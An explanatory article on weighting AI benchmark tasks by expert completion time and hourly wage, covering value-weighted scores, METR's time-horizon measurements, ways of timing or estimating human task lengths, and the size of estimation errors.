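# Weighting AI benchmark tasks by expert time and salary

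## What does it mean to weight a test task by time and salary?

Weighting by time and salary scores artificial intelligence (AI) systems by counting each test item in proportion to what it would cost to have a skilled person do it. The test's designers find out or estimate how many hours an expert needs for an item, then multiply the hours by the expert's hourly pay. The resulting dollar figure is the item's weight, so a week of engineering work counts for far more than a short email. Researchers also use the dollar figures outside the score, mostly to compare the cost of running an AI system with that of hiring a person.

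A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for grading them, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each task is a request that a model or a person attempts and a grader then marks. The grader may be a program, a human specialist or another AI model. Tasks range from multiple-choice questions to whole pieces of office work, such as preparing a price quotation from a client's email and a spreadsheet.

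A model's results are usually summarised by its pass rate, the share of tasks it completes to the required standard. Each task counts equally, so a model that passes 60 tasks out of 100 has a pass rate of 60%, whether those 60 would take a person five minutes each or five days each. Task lengths can vary widely within a single collection. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software and research tasks at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One task, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person about 3 seconds. Another, rewriting a program for testing financial trades so that it runs much faster on a graphics processor, takes about 8 hours. The second takes 9,600 times as long as the first, but both would count the same in a plain pass rate.

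Counting every item equally is a reasonable default. It suits a test whose items are similar in size, such as a school exam, and it prevents any single item from deciding the result. The score becomes hard to interpret when the items differ greatly in size and the reader wants to know how much work a model can do.

### Why designers turned to hours and dollars

Many of the best-known benchmarks resemble academic exams, and models have repeatedly saturated them, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished between models. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes how this pushed designers towards tests that track either how complex a task is for a human or how useful it is in real work.

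Economic effects appeared more slowly than such scores might have led people to expect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far, despite rapid progress in the models' capabilities. In November 2026 the economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, saw the beginnings of a productivity gain but called the signs "debatable and not large".

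The tests may be part of the explanation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a test. Coverage is also uneven. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to subjects like mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

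But slow growth does not prove that the tests measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In the paper introducing it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They argue for testing capabilities directly because adoption and growth statistics lag behind. Wan and colleagues have some evidence of such a lag. Among the tasks where they predict that AI would save workers substantial time, 79% show little use of Anthropic's model Claude.

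Weighting by hours and dollars corrects only how much each task in a benchmark counts relative to the others. It cannot account for an occupation that the designers left out, or correct the score of a model whose developer trained it specifically for the benchmark.

### Task value and the value-weighted score

The dollar figure for a task is its task value:

V = T × W

T is the expert completion time, the hours a qualified person needs to finish the task to an acceptable standard, and W is that person's hourly wage. A task that takes an accountant three hours at $50 an hour has a task value of $150. Patwardhan and colleagues computed the values in GDPval this way, using the average estimated completion time and the occupation's median hourly wage in US government statistics. *$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to 400 professional tasks.

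The wage matters because hours alone can mislead about cost. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with two other collections of professional work. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of freelance design and multimedia projects, which average 29 hours each. APEX-Agents contains tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, which average 2 hours. The average freelance project takes more than fourteen times as long as the average APEX-Agents task, but the two may cost about the same. Clients paid about $600 on average for the freelance projects, and Brand and Burnham remark that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than that.

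A value-weighted score is the share of a benchmark's total task value that belongs to the tasks a model completes. For a benchmark of n tasks,

value-weighted score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of task i, here its task value, and sᵢ is 1 if the model passes the task and 0 if it fails. If every weight is the same, the formula gives the ordinary pass rate. A designer can also put hours alone, or a market price, in the place of wᵢ. And sᵢ need not be all or nothing. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a benchmark of 100 office tasks from the Chinese company Baidu, give partial credit to a document that meets some of the requirements, and zero to a file that fails basic checks such as whether it opens.

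The two kinds of score can differ widely. In an invented benchmark of three tasks, Model A passes only the smallest task and Model B passes only the largest.

| Task | Hours | Hourly wage | Task value | Share of total value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a contact list | 0.5 | $30 | $15 | 0.3% | pass | fail |
| Analyse a month of sales | 4 | $60 | $240 | 5.0% | fail | fail |
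| Review the contracts for a company purchase | 30 | $150 | $4,500 | 94.6% | fail | pass |
| Total | 34.5 | | $4,755 | | | |

Each model passes one of the three tasks, a pass rate of 33.3%. The value-weighted score is 15 ÷ 4,755, or 0.3%, for Model A and 4,500 ÷ 4,755, or 94.6%, for Model B. The contract review has 300 times the weight of the contact list because it takes 60 times as long and the person doing it earns five times as much. Weighting by hours alone would give scores of 1.4% and 87.0%, so most of the gap in this example comes from time, and the wage widens it.

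Suppose a third model passes both of the smaller tasks. Its pass rate is 66.7%, twice that of Model B, but its value-weighted score is only 5.4%, so Model B ranks higher when tasks are weighted by value. Whether that ranking makes sense depends on what the reader wants to know. The ranking also depends almost entirely on one task, because Model B would have scored zero if it had failed the contract review.

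Real benchmarks are skewed in the same way, though less extremely. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, report that their 240 projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost a mean of about $633 and a median of $200. Because the mean cost is about three times the median, a minority of large projects accounts for much of the total cost. The most expensive cost over $10,000, and one project of that size makes up about 7% of the $143,991 total but 0.4% of the pass rate.

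### Weights, difficulty and cost

This literature uses hours and dollars for three purposes, and a figure good enough for one may be useless for another.

Weighting tasks by expert time or dollar value changes how much each task contributes to the score, and sometimes which model comes first. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, GLM-5.2 has the highest plain average, 17.91 points against 17.51 for Qwen3.7-Plus, but Qwen3.7-Plus leads when tasks are weighted by human time or by price. Only the ratios between the weights affect the score. If a designer's wages are all 30% too low, the score stays the same because every weight shrinks by the same factor. Errors distort the score when they differ between tasks, for example when the hours are too high for lawyers but about right for clerks. Weighting by dollar value also assumes that a task with twice the value deserves twice the weight, although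 that value is the cost of paying an expert to do the task, which can differ from what the result is worth to its buyer.

Weighting by salary can also count pay twice. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value of AI output with the energy and money that the AI consumes, values each task by multiplying expert completion time by the median wage. It then weights occupations by their scale in GDP rather than by total wages, because the task values already include wages and counting them again would give well-paid occupations extra influence.

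When the figures are used as a scale of difficulty, tasks are ordered by time alone, so an hour of a lawyer's work ranks the same as an hour of a clerk's. Kwa and colleagues order tasks by how long people take to complete them, then estimate the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. This approach assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Zhou and colleagues' office tasks fit that pattern, since both people and models tended to score lower on the longer ones. A uniform error in the recorded times cancels out in a weighted score but not in a time horizon. If every recorded time were double the true one, the models would keep the same order, but each reported time horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

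Comparing the human cost of a task with the cost of running an AI requires time and salary figures that are right in absolute terms. A wage that is 30% too low makes the person look 30% cheaper. The human and the AI must also produce equivalent work, and often they do not. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the human price averages $6.86 per task and the models cost between $0.22 and $1.76, but the best human submissions averaged 27.79 points, ten more than the best model, so part of the apparent saving comes from accepting a worse document. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by counting the AI's cost only for projects it completes to the human standard and using the human price for the rest.

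Multiplying experts' hours by their wage can also understate the cost of correct work. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, hired 12 junior accountants for Mercor, a company that supplies expert labour to AI developers, and gave them simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark. Most attempts took between 30 and 180 minutes, and the accountants' average score was about 37%. Claude Opus 5 was correct on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under 10 minutes. The accountants' hours multiplied by their wage gives the cost of an attempt, but a correct set of accounts would cost considerably more because someone would have to find and fix the errors.

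*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, reports that the same model can cost very different amounts to run with different supporting software, even when its success rates are similar. The survey separates the cost of executing a task from the value of the work and from the return on deploying the system. That return also depends on the time people spend describing the job, checking the result and fixing failures, which T × W doesn't include.

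### Where the numbers come from

Designers have three main sources for these figures. One is a timed baseline, which is the measured time a person takes to complete the task. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, and used only the successful attempts when calculating task lengths. Collecting baselines is slow and expensive, and even this study relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

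A time estimate is a person's or model's judgement of how long a task would take, made without timing anyone doing it. Estimates cost far less than timed attempts, which matters for long tasks such as those in GDPval, which average 7 hours and run up to several weeks. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts in each occupation to rate each task's completion time, difficulty and quality.

A market price is what someone paid, or would pay, for the finished job, and it can replace T × W. Mazeika and colleagues bought past projects from freelancers and recorded what the original client had paid for each and how many hours the freelancer reported. But a price exists only for work that people buy and sell as a separate job. When Zhou and colleagues collected office requests from practitioners, about one task in five came with an explicit price, based on similar work the practitioner had outsourced.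 Three experts had to estimate a price for the rest.

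## How do benchmark designers find out how long an expert takes?

Designers can time people on the task, ask someone who has already done the job, ask experts to judge the time, or ask a language model. Timing gives the best evidence but costs the most, and each of the other methods relies more on guesswork than the one before. Designers also have to decide whose time to count, which alone can change the figure more than tenfold.

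### Timing people at work

METR's procedure is an example of careful timing. Kwa and colleagues used 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. They added seven eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench and 66 very short tasks of their own, each a single step in a programmer's work.

For HCAST, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They work in the same software environment as the AI, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR pays bonuses for succeeding and for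 finishing faster than others.

METR discards attempts that fail to reach the task's target score, along with those that have other problems, such as the use of a forbidden AI tool. It kept the times from 286 of about 460 HCAST attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. METR recorded 2,529 hours across all three sets of tasks, but the single-step tasks take only seconds, so the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench account for nearly all of that time, at about four and a half hours each.

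The other two sets follow different rules. On RE-Bench, people have a fixed eight hours to get the best score they can, and the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours becomes the pass mark. The designers therefore chose the eight hours and measured only the score. For the single steps, METR's own employees answer in a web application that stops the clock as soon as they choose a response, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is longer than some of these tasks take.

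Even a precise measurement can include time that has little to do with the task. The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone doing the same work in a regular job would skip much of that. In a weighted score, this overhead gives short tasks too much weight relative to long ones.

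Timing is also expensive. A METR researcher, replying to the post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, put the cost of timing people at over $150,000. Longer tasks would cost far more. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part.

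Long tasks therefore tend to go untimed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has measured times for only 5 of those 31. This is a problem for weighting tasks by hours or dollars, because the tasks with the largest weights are the least likely to have measured times.

### Asking the person who did the job

A designer who can't pay to have a task done again can ask the person who first did it how long it took. Mazeika and colleagues did this for the Remote Labor Index. One freelancer reported 60 hours for a 3D model and five short animations of a set of earbuds, and another reported 30 hours for a musical arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancers received an average of $41 for each old project they handed over. The average project in the benchmark took 29 hours, and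 timing someone on a new attempt of that length would cost $1,450 at METR's minimum rate.

Recalled hours come from real work for a paying client, so they may include time spent on questions to the client and revisions, which a benchmark usually leaves out. They may also include breaks, or omit work that the freelancer has forgotten. Brand and Burnham warn that such reports can be biased, but they take some reassurance from the strong correlation between the hours and what the freelancers earned. This correlation is weaker evidence if freelancers billed by the hour, because their pay would then depend on the hours they reported, and the two would agree even if the hours were wrong.

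Sometimes the person reporting the hours has a financial interest in the answer. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task whose contributor had to recruit a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. Nobody completed the task under METR's timed conditions, so METR based its estimate mainly on the tester's report. The contributor says both of them were honest but still distrusts the estimates. METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

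### Asking experts to judge

When METR has no successful timed attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes after consulting an expert. The researcher can draw on informal test runs and the measured lengths of similar tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of these estimates within a factor of 4 of the true length, compared with a factor of about 3 for a single timed attempt.

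Readers can't always tell whether a benchmark's completion times were estimated or measured. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval's completion times estimates, but Brand and Burnham write that the experts completed the tasks.

Experts can also sort tasks into broad time bands. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real problems in open-source software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers experienced in the programming language Python checked 1,699 candidate tasks, with three developers judging each one. The question about time was part of a longer questionnaire on whether the task was clear and its tests fair, so it added little to the cost.

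OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked the developers to imagine an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They then chose one of four bands for the time this engineer would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write it. In the final set, 196 tasks fell into the shortest band and 45 needed more than an hour. The research group Epoch AI counted only three that needed more than four hours.

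| Band | Example given to the developers | Tasks in the final set | Single figure used by Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Add some checks to a function | 196 | 3.9 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | Make a small change that needs some thought | 259 | 30 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewrite much of a function or edit several files | 42 | 2 hours |
| Over 4 hours | Research an obscure problem and change more than 100 lines | 3 | 8 hours |

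Bands let the developers avoid giving more precise estimates than they can make, but a weight has to be a single number. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each band's two ends and set the upper end of the longest band at 16 hours. A two-minute fix and a 14-minute fix therefore both count as 3.9 minutes. Using the ordinary midpoint of the shortest band, about 8 minutes, would double the weight of its 196 tasks.

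The developers also estimated the time after the instructions had shown them the accepted solution, which the engineer they were imagining would not have seen. A fix can look quick to someone who knows where the fault is. OpenAI cautions that the times assume an engineer who can figure out the solution, and it expects a typical engineer to fail on some of the tasks.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that the scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw during training. That affects what the scores mean, but not how long the tasks take people.

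### Asking a language model

A designer who can't afford to pay experts can ask a language model to estimate the times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* does this for WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. The researcher who runs the benchmark couldn't afford to pay people to attempt the problems, and instead asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a person would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on each problem, for a total of 340 predictions.

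Each prompt described the problem, the computer available and the imagined worker. The worker was a median AI researcher working alone, with internet access and ordinary code completion but no AI help, who could submit at most five solutions for scoring. The prompt also included programs that models had already written for the problem, one for each ten-point range of scores where such a program existed. These programs gave the model some idea of how hard each score was to reach. The model had to describe a workable approach before it estimated the time.

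The models' predictions for the same problem and score sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, with Claude Opus 4.5 typically at the low end. Before looking at the models' answers, the researcher had predicted times for three of the problems. These predictions were lower than the models' by a factor of 3 for the 25% score and a factor of 8 for the 95% score. The researcher is fairly sure that the models overestimate the time needed for the highest scores, because someone with weeks to spend could find shortcuts, such as labelling the data by hand. But nobody has timed a person on any of these problems, so neither set of guesses has been tested.

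With the models' predictions, the time horizon of the best AI systems doubled every 4.8 months. After the researcher adjusted the predictions to match the personal ones, it doubled at a similar rate, every 5.7 months, but the time horizons themselves fell by a factor of 3 to 8. An error of that size would make a dollar figure useless. At $50 an hour, a task that takes 40 hours by one guess and 5 by the other has a task value of either $2,000 or $250.

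### Whose time counts

All these methods need a reference person, and designers choose very different ones. WeirdML uses a median researcher. METR uses skilled contractors and acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. GDPval's experts had an average of 14 years' experience.

The time and the wage should come from the same kind of worker. GDPval multiplies the times of veteran workers by the median wage for the occupation. If those times reflect the veterans' own speed, and veterans are both faster and better paid than the median worker, the task value is too low for either kind of worker.

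Familiarity with the project can matter more than skill. Kwa and colleagues compared how long METR's code maintainers and outside contractors took to solve several real problems from METR's code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it. On the four problems with times for both groups, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long.

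At $60 an hour, the task value of that first fix is $5 for the maintainer and $81 for the contractor. The lower figure is reasonable for a company whose maintainer is available, and the higher one for a company that has to bring in a freelancer. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as ones that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The models' results in this small experiment also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

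The designer also has to decide whether the expert being timed may use AI. METR forbade it for HCAST but allowed it for RE-Bench. *Joules-to-GDP* compares recorded times for experts working with and without AI on 220 GDPval tasks. The recorded time covers preparation, reading the source files, doing the work and checking it. With AI, it also covers writing prompts, waiting for output and correcting it. Experts using AI took about 23% less time on average.

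The model GLM 5.2 equalled or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it did the unassisted work. The experts therefore seem to have produced better work in less time when they used AI, so the 23% probably understates how much the AI helped.

The time also depends on what counts as finished. WeirdML has five completion times for each problem because a score of 95% takes longer to reach than a score of 25%. For SWE-bench Verified, the imagined engineer finishes when the code is written, before anyone reviews it. In METR's experiment, maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each solution, which is a much larger addition to a five-minute fix than to a day's work.

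### Failed attempts and averages

Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for two reasons. They would have needed many more attempts than they could collect to work out how the chance of success rises with time. People also often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or interruptions. The payment scheme added to these failures, because a contractor could earn more by giving up early and moving on to an easier task.

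People who give up on a task are often those who would have needed the longest, so counting only successful attempts can make the task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

METR also mostly cut attempts off at eight hours, which adds to the problem. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. Both would get about the same measured length, because only the people who finish within eight hours count.

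METR mentions survival analysis as an alternative. These statistical methods would treat a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, which would increase the measured task lengths.

A designer who cares about cost could include the hours spent on failed attempts. Suppose ten people try a task. Four succeed after three hours each, and six give up after five hours each. The successful attempts average three hours, but an employer who paid all ten people would have paid for 42 hours of work and received four finished jobs, or 10.5 hours per job.

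The designer then has to turn several successful times into one number. Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours:

arithmetic mean = (1 + 2 + 8) ÷ 3 = 3.7 hours

geometric mean = ∛(1 × 2 × 8) = ∛16 = 2.5 hours

The slowest person raises the arithmetic mean much more than the geometric mean. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts the models' success better. Taking twice as long as usual tends to be about as common as taking half as long, and the geometric mean suits data of that kind. METR says the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25%.

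The arithmetic mean is the better choice for pricing. An employer who pays all three people pays for 11 hours, or 3.7 hours per job. A budget based on the geometric mean would cover only 7.6 of those hours.

The choice of mean can also change a weighted score, because the two means differ more for tasks on which people's times vary more. If all three people need exactly 3 hours for a second task, both means are 3 hours. The second task then has more weight than the first under the geometric mean and less under the arithmetic mean.

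### A thousand one-hour problems

METR counts work as a single task only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts. For example, it counts 1,000 separate mathematics problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few details isn't a single long task either, because many people could each read part of it. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

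The rule makes sense for a measure of difficulty. A model that can solve a one-hour problem can attempt 1,000 of them in separate runs, but success at those would be little evidence that it could keep a single project going for 1,000 hours.

A designer pricing work would add up all the hours, because an employer pays for all of them. At $50 an hour, the 1,000 problems cost $50,000, whether one person works on them for six months or 1,000 people spend an hour each. Multiplying METR's task length by a wage would therefore undervalue repetitive work. If a clerk enters 200 invoices at three minutes each, the task length under METR's rule is three minutes, worth $1.50 at $30 an hour, but the employer pays for ten hours, or $300.

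## How accurate are the time estimates?

In March 2026, METR analysed its own data and put the error margin at a factor of four for time estimates and three for single timed attempts. A task that takes eight hours could therefore easily be listed in a benchmark as two hours or thirty, and its dollar value would be wrong by the same factor.

### How METR measured the error

Nobody can observe a task's true length, because skilled people take different amounts of time over the same work. METR models each person's time as the true length multiplied by a random error, and estimates the true length as the geometric mean of the successful times. On tasks that several people had finished, METR could see how widely their times varied around that mean. For some tasks, a researcher had estimated the length before anyone finished the task under timing. METR judged these estimates by comparing them with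 the times people later recorded.

The errors are multiples because an extra hour matters little on a 20-hour task and a great deal on a five-minute one. Taking the logarithm of the times puts double the true length and half the true length at the same distance from the truth. On this scale the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 0.78 for a single timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. About 80% of normally distributed errors lie within 1.28 standard deviations of zero, so the corresponding multiples are:

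single timed attempt: e^(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7

estimate: e^(1.28 × 1.05) = 3.8

METR rounds these to 3 and 4. The gap is small given that timing a person on a long task costs hundreds of dollars and an estimate costs very little. Timing's advantage grows when more people attempt the task. With three successful attempts, the standard deviation falls to 0.78 ÷ √3 = 0.45, and 80% of the averages lie within a factor of 1.8.

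Barry, who had built a separate statistical model of METR's data, recalled in a forum comment being told that only 60% of the estimates fell within a factor of 3 of the average timed result. A standard deviation of 1.05 implies about 70%. His figure is second-hand, and noise in the timed results could explain the difference. If each estimate were compared with one person's time, the error in the estimate and the noise in that time would combine to a standard deviation of 1.31, which implies 60%.

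### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look

When errors are this large, the longest estimates in a list are probably long partly because they are too high. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that truly take 2 hours and 10 that truly take 16 hours, and someone estimates each with METR's typical error. About nine of the two-hour tasks will be listed at eight hours or more, along with seven or eight of the 16-hour tasks. More than half of the tasks listed as that long will therefore be two-hour tasks. This happens even though the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, because the benchmark has far more short tasks than long ones.

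Overestimated task times affect any benchmark that weights by time or value, because the overestimated tasks receive the largest weights. They also affect METR's time horizons, since a model that solves a two-hour task listed at eight hours gets credit for an eight-hour task.

METR used two methods to test how much errors in the time estimates affect its results. The simpler one was to cap every task length at eight hours, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by 10–15% and had less effect on older ones. Some models still had time horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the high results. But the cap doesn't correct errors in lengths below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six.

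The other method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added random errors to the task lengths, creating 200 simulated datasets at each level of added noise. It recalculated the time horizons for each dataset and measured how quickly they rose as the noise increased. Then it extended that relationship backwards to estimate what the time horizons would have been if the task lengths had contained no errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest time horizon at the time, this lowered the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 36%.

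Extending a trend beyond the data is risky, and METR warns against relying on the exact figure. In its simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR thinks a reduction of around 30% is plausible for the best models but can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. Reassuringly, different ways of fitting the data agreed better after the correction, with four versions giving time horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

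The correction made little difference for models released before Claude Opus 4.5, because their time horizons were further from the longest estimates, where the overestimated tasks are concentrated.

Noise has the opposite effect on the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. This measure depends on how rarely a model fails shorter tasks. If a four-hour task is listed at one hour, a model that fails it looks unreliable at short tasks. METR thinks the true 80% time horizons may be about 20% higher than the reported ones, again with wide uncertainty.

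### Errors that push every task the same way

Random errors in task lengths scatter in both directions, but a systematic error makes most lengths too long or most too short, and collecting more tasks doesn't remove it. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested both kinds of error by recalculating METR's results with task lengths treated as uncertain.

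Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals around the time horizons by 14%. The increase is modest partly because the intervals were already very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central figure of 12 hours literally, because the collection has few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guesses.

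A systematic error had a much larger effect. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Timing the wrong people could realistically cause an error of about this size, if METR's contractors were all as fast as the quicker people in the group or all as slow as the slower ones.

Failed attempts are a known source of systematic error. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them, which METR doesn't do, increases the estimated task lengths and so raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. METR's SIMEX correction is about as large but lowers them, so applying only one of the two corrections could give a less accurate figure than METR's original.

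There is also a systematic error in the opposite direction. METR says its task lengths are probably too long for professionals' everyday work, because the contractors it times lack the background a company's own staff would have.

### Why trends survive

The time horizons changed a lot in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

If every time estimate is wrong by the same factor, the error doesn't affect the growth rate. Suppose one model has a time horizon of 1 hour and a later one has 4 hours, which is two doublings. If every task really takes half as long as estimated, the true figures are 30 minutes and 2 hours, which is still two doublings. The error does change the date at which models reach a given level, but not by much when growth is fast. At one doubling every seven months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by a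 little over eight months, and even a factor of 10 shifts it by less than two years.

Random errors in the time estimates tend to average out across many tasks, though not exactly. METR found that adding independent noise to the human times had very little effect on its trend. The task lengths also span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so a twofold error at one end changes that span by only one doubling.

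Over a shorter period the same error can be serious. Suppose the estimates are correct for tasks estimated at 2 hours but double the true length for tasks estimated at 8 hours. An apparent rise from 2 to 8 hours, or two doublings, is then really a rise from 2 to 4 hours, or one doubling, so progress appears twice as fast as it was. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

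ErnestScribbler describes another possible error of this kind, which couldn't be tested with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the times for easier tasks. Recent models would then have longer time horizons than METR reports, and time horizons would be growing faster than reported. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

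METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that estimates that assume familiarity with a project distort short tasks most. The developers who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified imagined an engineer who already knew the code. If an outsider needed two hours to learn it, a 10-minute fix would take 130 minutes, 13 times the estimate, while an eight-hour job would take ten hours, 1.25 times the estimate. This error changes the ratios between tasks, so it can alter both a trend and a weighted score.

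The choice of tasks can matter as much as their lengths. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The long-run doubling time stayed within its earlier confidence interval, but the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which again shows that recent trends are less stable than long-run ones.

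### Tasks too long to time

As models improve, benchmarks need longer tasks, and designers have to rely more on estimates. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

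METR's March figure for the accuracy of estimates may be too optimistic for tasks like these. It comes from tasks that had both an estimate and a successful timed attempt, which excludes any task that nobody finished. METR's earlier collection had measured times for only five tasks of eight hours or more, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well anyone can estimate a task that takes several weeks. Open-ended work is also harder to estimate because the estimator has to decide how good the result must be before the person can stop.

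### Estimates from language models

The evidence on language models as estimators is weaker still, because nobody has timed people on the problems in *WeirdML Time Horizons*. The researcher tried an indirect check. If the predicted times are a good guide to difficulty, GPT-5 should have about the same time horizon whether the calculation uses the easy, medium or hard target scores. Its time horizon was shorter for the hard targets. Adjusting the models' predictions to the researcher's own made the mismatch worse, because this shortened the times for the hard targets most.

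That result slightly favours the models' predictions, but it isn't conclusive. Two tasks that take a person equally long can still differ in difficulty for a model, since one may need a single clever insight and the other a lot of routine code that a model can write easily. This difference could explain the mismatch even if every predicted time were correct. The researcher was unsure how to interpret it, and trusts the trend much more than the individual time horizons.

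### From hours to dollars

Any error in a time estimate carries over to the task value when the estimate is multiplied by a wage. For a task truly worth $500, an estimate with METR's typical error gives a value between $130 and $1,920 four times out of five, even if the wage is exactly right.

Errors in the time estimates cancel only partly in a benchmark's total dollar value, because overestimating by a given factor adds more dollars than underestimating by the same factor removes. For example, if two tasks are each worth $300, and one estimate is three times too high and the other three times too low, the listed values are $900 and $100, which total $1,000 instead of $600.

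Suppose estimates are right at the median, so that half are too high and half too low, and their logarithms have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The average estimate is then too high by a factor of e^(σ²/2). With METR's figure of 1.05:

e^(1.05² ÷ 2) = e^0.551 = 1.74

A benchmark of 200 tasks truly worth $400 each has a total value of $80,000, but its listed values would add up to about $139,000. Adding more tasks doesn't correct the overestimate, because the total only gets closer to 1.74 times the true value.

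An employer would really pay some of that excess, because METR's "true length" is the time a typical person needs, and slow workers raise the average bill above that level. With a standard deviation of 0.78 between people, the average time is e^(0.78² ÷ 2) = 1.36 times the typical time. The estimates are therefore too high by a factor of 1.74 ÷ 1.36, or 1.28, compared with the cost of hiring people at random from METR's pool and counting only successful attempts.

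The calculation also assumes, as METR's noise model does, that the median estimate is correct. If people habitually guess low, the two errors offset each other. Estimates typically 42% below the true length would give the correct total, although most individual task values would still be wrong.

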